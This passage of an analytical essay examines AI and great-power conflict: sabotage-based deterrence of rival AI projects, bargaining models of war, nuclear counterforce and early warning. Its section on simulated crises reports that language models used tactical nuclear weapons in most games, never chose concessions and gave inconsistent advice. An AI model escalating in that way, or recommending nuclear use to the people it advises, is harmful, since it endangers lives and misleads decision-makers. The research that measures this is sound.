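The 2027 request weakens the point about spending, at least for the United States. Chinese spending has grown at the same steady rate for a decade, and much of the new American money is for replacing missiles fired at Iran, so the two countries may be modernising in parallel more than responding to each other. That could change if Congress funds the drone programme and China responds with a large increase of its own. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* adds that arms races don't reliably lead to war, which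 depends more on how hostile the rivals are and whether attackers have the advantage.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would restrain a race for superintelligence. If one state came close to a monopoly, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expects this has little reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes relations between the major powers.

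*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder that begins with spying on developers. A state could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at the building, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that burying data centres probably wouldn't protect them, because construction would take three to five times as long and the sites would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

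They also want the major powers to keep the threat credible without starting a war. States would agree to leave data centres unfortified, build them far from cities, and tell each other in advance what would provoke each step of escalation. They would also accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reveal only whether a site is following the rules, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs chatbots.

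The threat of sabotage works only if leaders know about it and believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that someone important may not know about it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists further requirements, including a clear line that rivals can monitor, the means to sabotage a project and leaders willing to use them. Security at AI companies would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies, an odd goal for any government. The June memorandum instead directs agencies to help companies protect their data centres.

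Past sabotage has mostly just delayed its targets. The Stuxnet worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, apparently destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within about a year. AI developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so an attack they noticed quickly might set them back only days. Physical attacks can do more lasting damage, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf did, but those were commercial sites close to Iran.

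Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such standoff to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what AI developers can do. They think the delay would still give researchers more time to make AI safe. They add that sabotage could escalate into war, but so could an unrestrained race.

The proposal also assumes that a lead in AI could give one state a monopoly on power. If factories and officers limit the value of that lead, rivals have less reason to attack. They might still attack if their leaders believed the lead would bring a monopoly, so exaggerated beliefs about AI could cause a conflict.

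A leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that it won't abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling game, in which one state nears a decisive advantage and its rival decides whether to attack first. A state planning to dominate could also promise restraint, so a useful signal has to be one that such a state wouldn't send. Giving a rival irrevocable access to the leader's model might be such a signal. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leader could put its model on sealed devices that the rival controls, so that the rival could always use the model but not copy it.

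### Questions the economists left open

Agrawal and colleagues pose several research questions about AI and military power in their introduction to a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research volume on AI and political economy. They ask what civilian innovation loses when governments hire AI researchers for defence, and how a state that doesn't know which war it will fight should divide its money between stocks of AI hardware and people who can adapt. They also ask how rivals' ignorance of each other's AI affects arms races and the chance of a pre-emptive strike, and whether military spending on AI deters conflict or escalates it.

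Roussel and colleagues and *Demonstrating Restraint* both model the question about ignorance and pre-emption, but with assumed payoffs instead of data. The question about spending might be easier to study. If Congress funds the missiles in the 2027 request but not the drones, analysts could compare how China responds in each area, though a single case would prove little.

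## Crisis stability and nuclear deterrence among the major powers

Governments that misjudge each other's AI could end up in a war that neither would have chosen with better information. War destroys lives and money, so a deal beforehand would nearly always have left both sides better off. Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to study why governments miss such deals, and they can also use it to show how AI changes the chances of reaching one.

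### A deal both sides prefer to fighting

Suppose two states want the same territory, which is worth 100 to each. State 1 would win a war 60 percent of the time, and the war would do damage worth 10 to each state. State 1 expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than 50. State 2 expects 40 − 10 = 30, so it prefers any deal that gives State 1 less than 70. Every split that gives State 1 between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. The range is 20 wide because the war would do 20 in total damage to the two states.

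*Blood and robots* (Gartzke 2019) reviews the usual explanations for why wars happen anyway. Sometimes the prize is hard to divide, though one side can usually pay the other for it. A state may also doubt that a rising rival will keep its promises. The explanation that matters most for AI is that the two sides disagree about who would win, and both have a reason to bluff. If State 1 believes it would win 85 percent of the time, it will hold out for 75. State 2, which still believes the figure is 60 percent, will offer no more than 70. In this example, any disagreement of more than 20 percentage points rules out a deal.

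AI can change the chance of winning, the costs, the size of the prize and the uncertainty, as Lindsay points out.

| What AI changes | Least State 1 accepts | Most State 2 gives up | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| State 1's chance of winning rises to 85%, and both know it | 75 | 95 | 20 |
| State 1's chance rises to 85%, and State 2 doesn't know | 75 | 70 | No deal |
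| Fighting costs each state 3 instead of 10 | 57 | 63 | 6 |
| Fighting costs State 2 25 instead of 10 | 50 | 85 | 35 |
| The territory is worth 200 instead of 100 | 110 | 130 | 20 |

A known gain in strength moves the bargaining range without narrowing it. State 2 gives up more territory, but neither side has a new reason to fight. Drones that replace soldiers on both sides are more dangerous because they lower the cost of war. This narrows the range, and a disagreement of seven points is then enough to prevent a deal. A more valuable prize has a similar effect. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so AI gives both China and the United States more reason to care about the island. If its value doubles while the cost of war stays the same, a disagreement of just over ten points prevents a deal.

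Gartzke expects cheaper fighting to make conflict more frequent and less decisive. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation that models major powers confronting each other over a third country, also finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely. They could improve the attacker's chances, lower the economic costs of fighting or raise its political benefits, but each effect is small and none is certain. The dissertation recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its chances of winning and mobilise more cheaply, which deters attackers, and give less priority to making fighting cheaper.

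Lindsay doubts that losses in war will become small, since both sides in Ukraine use drones in a war of attrition. He also notes that attacks that risk few lives are weak evidence of a state's determination. A state that sends only drones may have picked the most effective weapon, or it may be unwilling to lose anybody, and its target can't tell which. The target may then attack civilians, who are still vulnerable. Lindsay cites research on Pakistan in which militants hit by drone strikes went on to attack civilians more often.

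### Strength that rivals can't count

A government can show missiles to a rival without losing them, which makes them useful in bargaining, but revealing secret data can destroy their value. Suppose State 1 has recordings that let it find State 2's submarines, raising its chance of winning a war from 60 to 85 percent. If it keeps the recordings secret, State 2 still puts that chance at 60 percent and there is no deal. If it reveals them, State 2 changes how its submarines sound and the advantage disappears. State 1 can benefit only by fighting. Lindsay says this is one reason threats work poorly in cyber operations, which rely on flaws that the victim would fix if it knew about them.

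Good judgment is also hard to reveal because a government can boast about its officers whether the officers are excellent or poor, and exercises show only part of their quality. Leaders may be wrong about their own forces too, as Russia's seem to have been about their army in early 2022. Two states whose strength lies mostly in officers and secret data can therefore disagree much more about who would win than two states that compare fleets.

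Better prediction might reduce such disagreements by helping each side watch the other. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a blog post from a summer research project at Stanford, cites a study by Early and Gartzke which found that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to get into disputes with many deaths. The evidence is weak, because states with satellites also tend to be rich and well armed. The post is also sceptical, because governments that feel watched can find new ways to be unpredictable. I expect AI to help much more with counting ships, silos and missile factories than with estimating how well a rival's headquarters works. If so, a larger share of the surprises in future wars will come from errors of judgment.

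### Fast wars and long wars

Crisis stability depends on how much either side gains by striking first. Suppose that, in the example, attacking first adds 15 points to a state's chance of winning. State 1 then wins 75 percent of the time if it strikes first and 45 percent if State 2 does. Since war costs each state 10 points, State 1 wants at least 65 to hold back. State 2 could get 45 by attacking, so it will give up no more than 55. No deal satisfies both, even though they agree on every number. This happens whenever the advantage of going first rather than second, here 30 points, is larger than the total cost of the war, here 20.

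Horowitz warned in a 2019 article, *When speed kills*, that AI could lead governments to expect defeat within hours if they wait. That would give them a strong reason to act first, and to hand decisions to machines before they trust them. Scharre worries about unintended "flash wars", which he compares to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion dollars in minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. Two armies whose weapons react to each other have no equivalent body that could pause them both.

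Goldfarb and Lindsay question whether replacing people with AI will speed up combat. They forecast long, indecisive wars instead, because enemies will change the problem the AI is meant to solve and attack the human judgment it depends on.

Looking at the steps between finding a target and hitting it helps to judge between the two forecasts. If an army needs ten minutes to find a target, ten to approve a strike and ten to carry it out, software that finds targets instantly cuts the cycle from 30 minutes to 20. To strike within seconds, the army must also stop requiring human approval for each strike and use weapons that arrive almost at once. That is plausible for missile defence, cyberattacks and drones that are already overhead, where commanders can write the rules beforehand, but much less so for a whole campaign.

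The Iran war fits both forecasts. Striking first paid off in the fighting, but nine months later there is no settlement. A government can therefore predict the first week of a war correctly and still misjudge the war as a whole. This matters for stability because a long war is expensive, and the expense restrains leaders only if they foresee it. If each state in the example expected a war to cost it 30 instead of 10, State 1 would accept 45 and State 2 would give up as much as 75, so they could make a deal despite the advantage of striking first.

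Rules about accidents could help prevent flash wars. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used from 1972 to keep collisions and near misses from escalating. Governments would share information about how they deploy AI-enabled forces. A general who saw a drone behave strangely would then have a possible explanation other than an attack, and someone to call. The agreement would not stop a government that wanted to strike first.

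### Whether AI could find the nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that two nuclear states should nearly always be able to reach a deal. That depends on both being able to retaliate after a surprise attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Rodriguez in a podcast interview recorded in November 2025 that AI can't give any state total dominance while its rivals keep that capability. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could take away a rival's second-strike capability. Counterforce, an attack on the opponent's nuclear weapons, might then end a war in hours.

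States protect their nuclear weapons by burying them in concrete silos or hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers. AI mainly threatens the hidden ones, and an attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of them.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | Under 1% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Better prediction alone can't achieve such figures. The attacker has to find each launcher, track it until the weapon arrives, get a working weapon there and destroy the target. If each of these four steps succeeds 98 percent of the time, about eight launchers in 100 survive. If AI makes the finding perfect and the other steps stay the same, about six survive.

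Real hunts for missiles have done far worse. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's missile force after years of preparation, which included smuggling drones into the country. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves and only tens in later ones. That was a great success for a conventional campaign, but it would have been a catastrophic failure if the missiles Iran still fired had been nuclear. In 2026 the United States hunted Iran's missiles for 38 days with control of the air and the Maven AI system, and Iran was still launching when the fighting resumed in July.

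Among the major powers, China worries most about whether its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. CSIS calculates how much of China's arsenal would survive an American nuclear strike, using a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020. China is building 350 new silos, but they are easy to find, and CSIS estimates that no more than two or three of their missiles would survive even in 2035. If China's mobile missiles were on high alert, at most 22 launchers would survive a strike in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads. China usually has one missile submarine on patrol. Its submarines are about 100 times as noisy as American and Russian ones, and their missiles can't reach most of the United States from the safe waters near China's coast.

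Even so, CSIS thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit this advantage, and most of its reasons concern weapons. Washington would probably hold half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia. If the other half is about 850, aiming two at each new Chinese silo would use 700 and leave about 150 for all other targets. Tomahawks and other cruise missiles would have to supplement them, but a war might already have used those up, and they lack the range to reach silos deep inside China. Aircraft could wait overhead for mobile launchers to appear only if the United States controlled the airspace. Fewer than 30 Chinese warheads might survive, but each would have a yield of 425 kilotons. If 30 were launched and missile defences stopped 80 percent of them, six would still get through.

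Finding submarines would take many sensors even with better AI prediction. If a submarine patrols 10 million square kilometres of ocean and a listening device can hear it from 10 kilometres away, covering the whole area takes about 32,000 devices. If AI picks out fainter sounds and doubles that distance, it takes about 8,000, so prediction replaces about three quarters of the sensors. The attacker still has to build, place and power the remaining 8,000, which the submarine's owner can look for and cut. It also needs a weapon close to every submarine at the same moment.

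The defender can use the same technology. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect new sensors to make mobile weapons easier to track, but they also expect new ways to deceive attackers and better warning and communications. Decoys only have to leave the attacker unsure. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* adds that an attacker can hardly check whether its predictions are right without risking a nuclear war. An officer whose software appears to have located every Chinese launcher has no record of earlier disarming strikes by which to judge its accuracy.

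Fear of a counterforce strike can make a crisis more dangerous even if the strike would fail. *Against racing to AGI* warns that states which doubt their weapons would survive will move towards hair-trigger alert and act on more ambiguous signs of attack. Ordinary targeting could produce such signs. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so American software that found DF-26 launchers in a war over Taiwan might also be locating part of China's nuclear force. If the United States destroyed them to protect an aircraft carrier, Beijing could see the start of a disarming strike. The software may estimate which warhead a launcher carries, but someone has to decide how much nuclear risk to accept to protect the carrier.

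### Who decides that an attack has begun

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. A simple calculation suggests why such doubt is sensible. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and that a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 9 percent.

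Horowitz points out that developers would have to train AI for this job on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones. He worries more that a government that trusted its software might employ fewer watch officers, and that those who remained might stop questioning the software. He expects people to trust new technology too much at first and sometimes too little later, so the most dangerous period may be soon after a system enters service.

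Horowitz thinks governments' choices will depend mainly on how sure they are that their weapons would survive an attack. A confident government can wait for better information, but a nervous one has a reason to automate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would pass launch authority to lower commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and headquarters did not answer. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a similar argument by two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response because new missiles leave so little warning time. CSIS counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites. By Horowitz's reasoning, this makes China one of the states most tempted to use AI to compensate, even though Xi agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should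 control nuclear weapons.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Seven of the nine nuclear states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, but AI could still draft the options those people choose from. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models behave as leaders in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, each between two invented powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and could differ from what they had announced.

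At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent included threats of strategic nuclear attack. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent reduced its own escalation only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every open-ended game against the other models, but when the scenario had a deadline, it escalated sharply and won 75 percent of its games.

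The rules account for some of this, because the side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a five-point lead won the game. Payne also included accidents, which had a 5 to 15 percent chance of pushing a nuclear-level action up by one to three steps. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that some of Payne's results nevertheless count the two accidental wars among the models' actions. Payne does say that accidents caused them, and the objection doesn't apply to the frequent tactical nuclear use. The effect of a deadline is hard to separate from that of the story around it, because there were only 21 games and the deadlines were built into particular scenarios.

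League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) reports a different result from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. AI players that set their own aims and described their moves freely found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times and can't tell whether the aim or the free choice of moves made the difference. If it was the aim, the models were largely carrying out a judgment that the game's designers had made.

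Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that language models fail to de-escalate in war games because of their training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy has much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. They also insist that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave.

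*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues 2026), a much larger test, found far less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers. Part of the gap from Payne's 95 percent arises because his figure counts whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two players. If each of the roughly 31 choices in a game had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules of the games and from players provoking each other.

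For a headquarters, the most useful finding may be how inconsistent the answers were. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the two countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. A staff that asked only once, in one language, would not know how much of the advice was due to chance.

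### A window in the western Pacific

In every one of Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, the models' output included the argument that they had to act before an opportunity closed, but the scenario had included a warning that the opportunity might not return. Some American analysts fear that Chinese leaders could reason the same way about Taiwan. The Iran war has left the United States short of long-range missiles and interceptors until about 2030. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research organisation, expects the United States and its allies to gain many more strike missiles, interceptors, B-21 stealth bombers and attack submarines in the early 2030s. Chinese leaders could conclude that their best chance of taking Taiwan will come in the next few years.

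The bargaining model shows when that would matter. Suppose winning a war is worth 100 to China, fighting one costs it 10, and its chance of winning is 50 percent now but 25 percent in 2031. War is then worth 40 to China now and 15 later. If peace is worth 20, because it brings trade and some hope of unification by other means, China gains by attacking now. Taiwan and the United States could promise it something better, but after 2031 they would have little reason to keep the promise. If a war costs China 40, however, war now is worth only 10, so China prefers peace even though its chance of winning will fall.

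Invading Taiwan would probably do China serious harm. Its forces would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea, and a failed landing could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. A war would also interrupt much of China's trade and risk nuclear escalation against the United States, which has a stronger arsenal. American officials have said since 2023 that Xi ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but they have also said this does not mean he has decided to attack.

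China's shortage of experienced commanders is harder to measure than America's shortage of missiles, so Xi could see the American shortage clearly and underestimate China's.

The US Army and Marine Corps plan to fire missiles at Chinese ships from mobile launchers on Pacific islands, which could partly make up for the American shortage. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) treats the launchers' survival as an open question that may depend on defeating Chinese surveillance. Islands offer fewer hiding places than the interior of China, so AI-aided search threatens these American launchers more than Chinese launchers in the interior.

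A shortage of conventional missiles also forces leaders to consider nuclear weapons sooner. If the United States used up its long-range anti-ship missiles in the first week of a war over Taiwan, the president would have to send ships and aircraft closer to the Chinese coast, accept the loss of the island or threaten nuclear use. With enough missiles for three months, the president would have time to negotiate before facing that choice.
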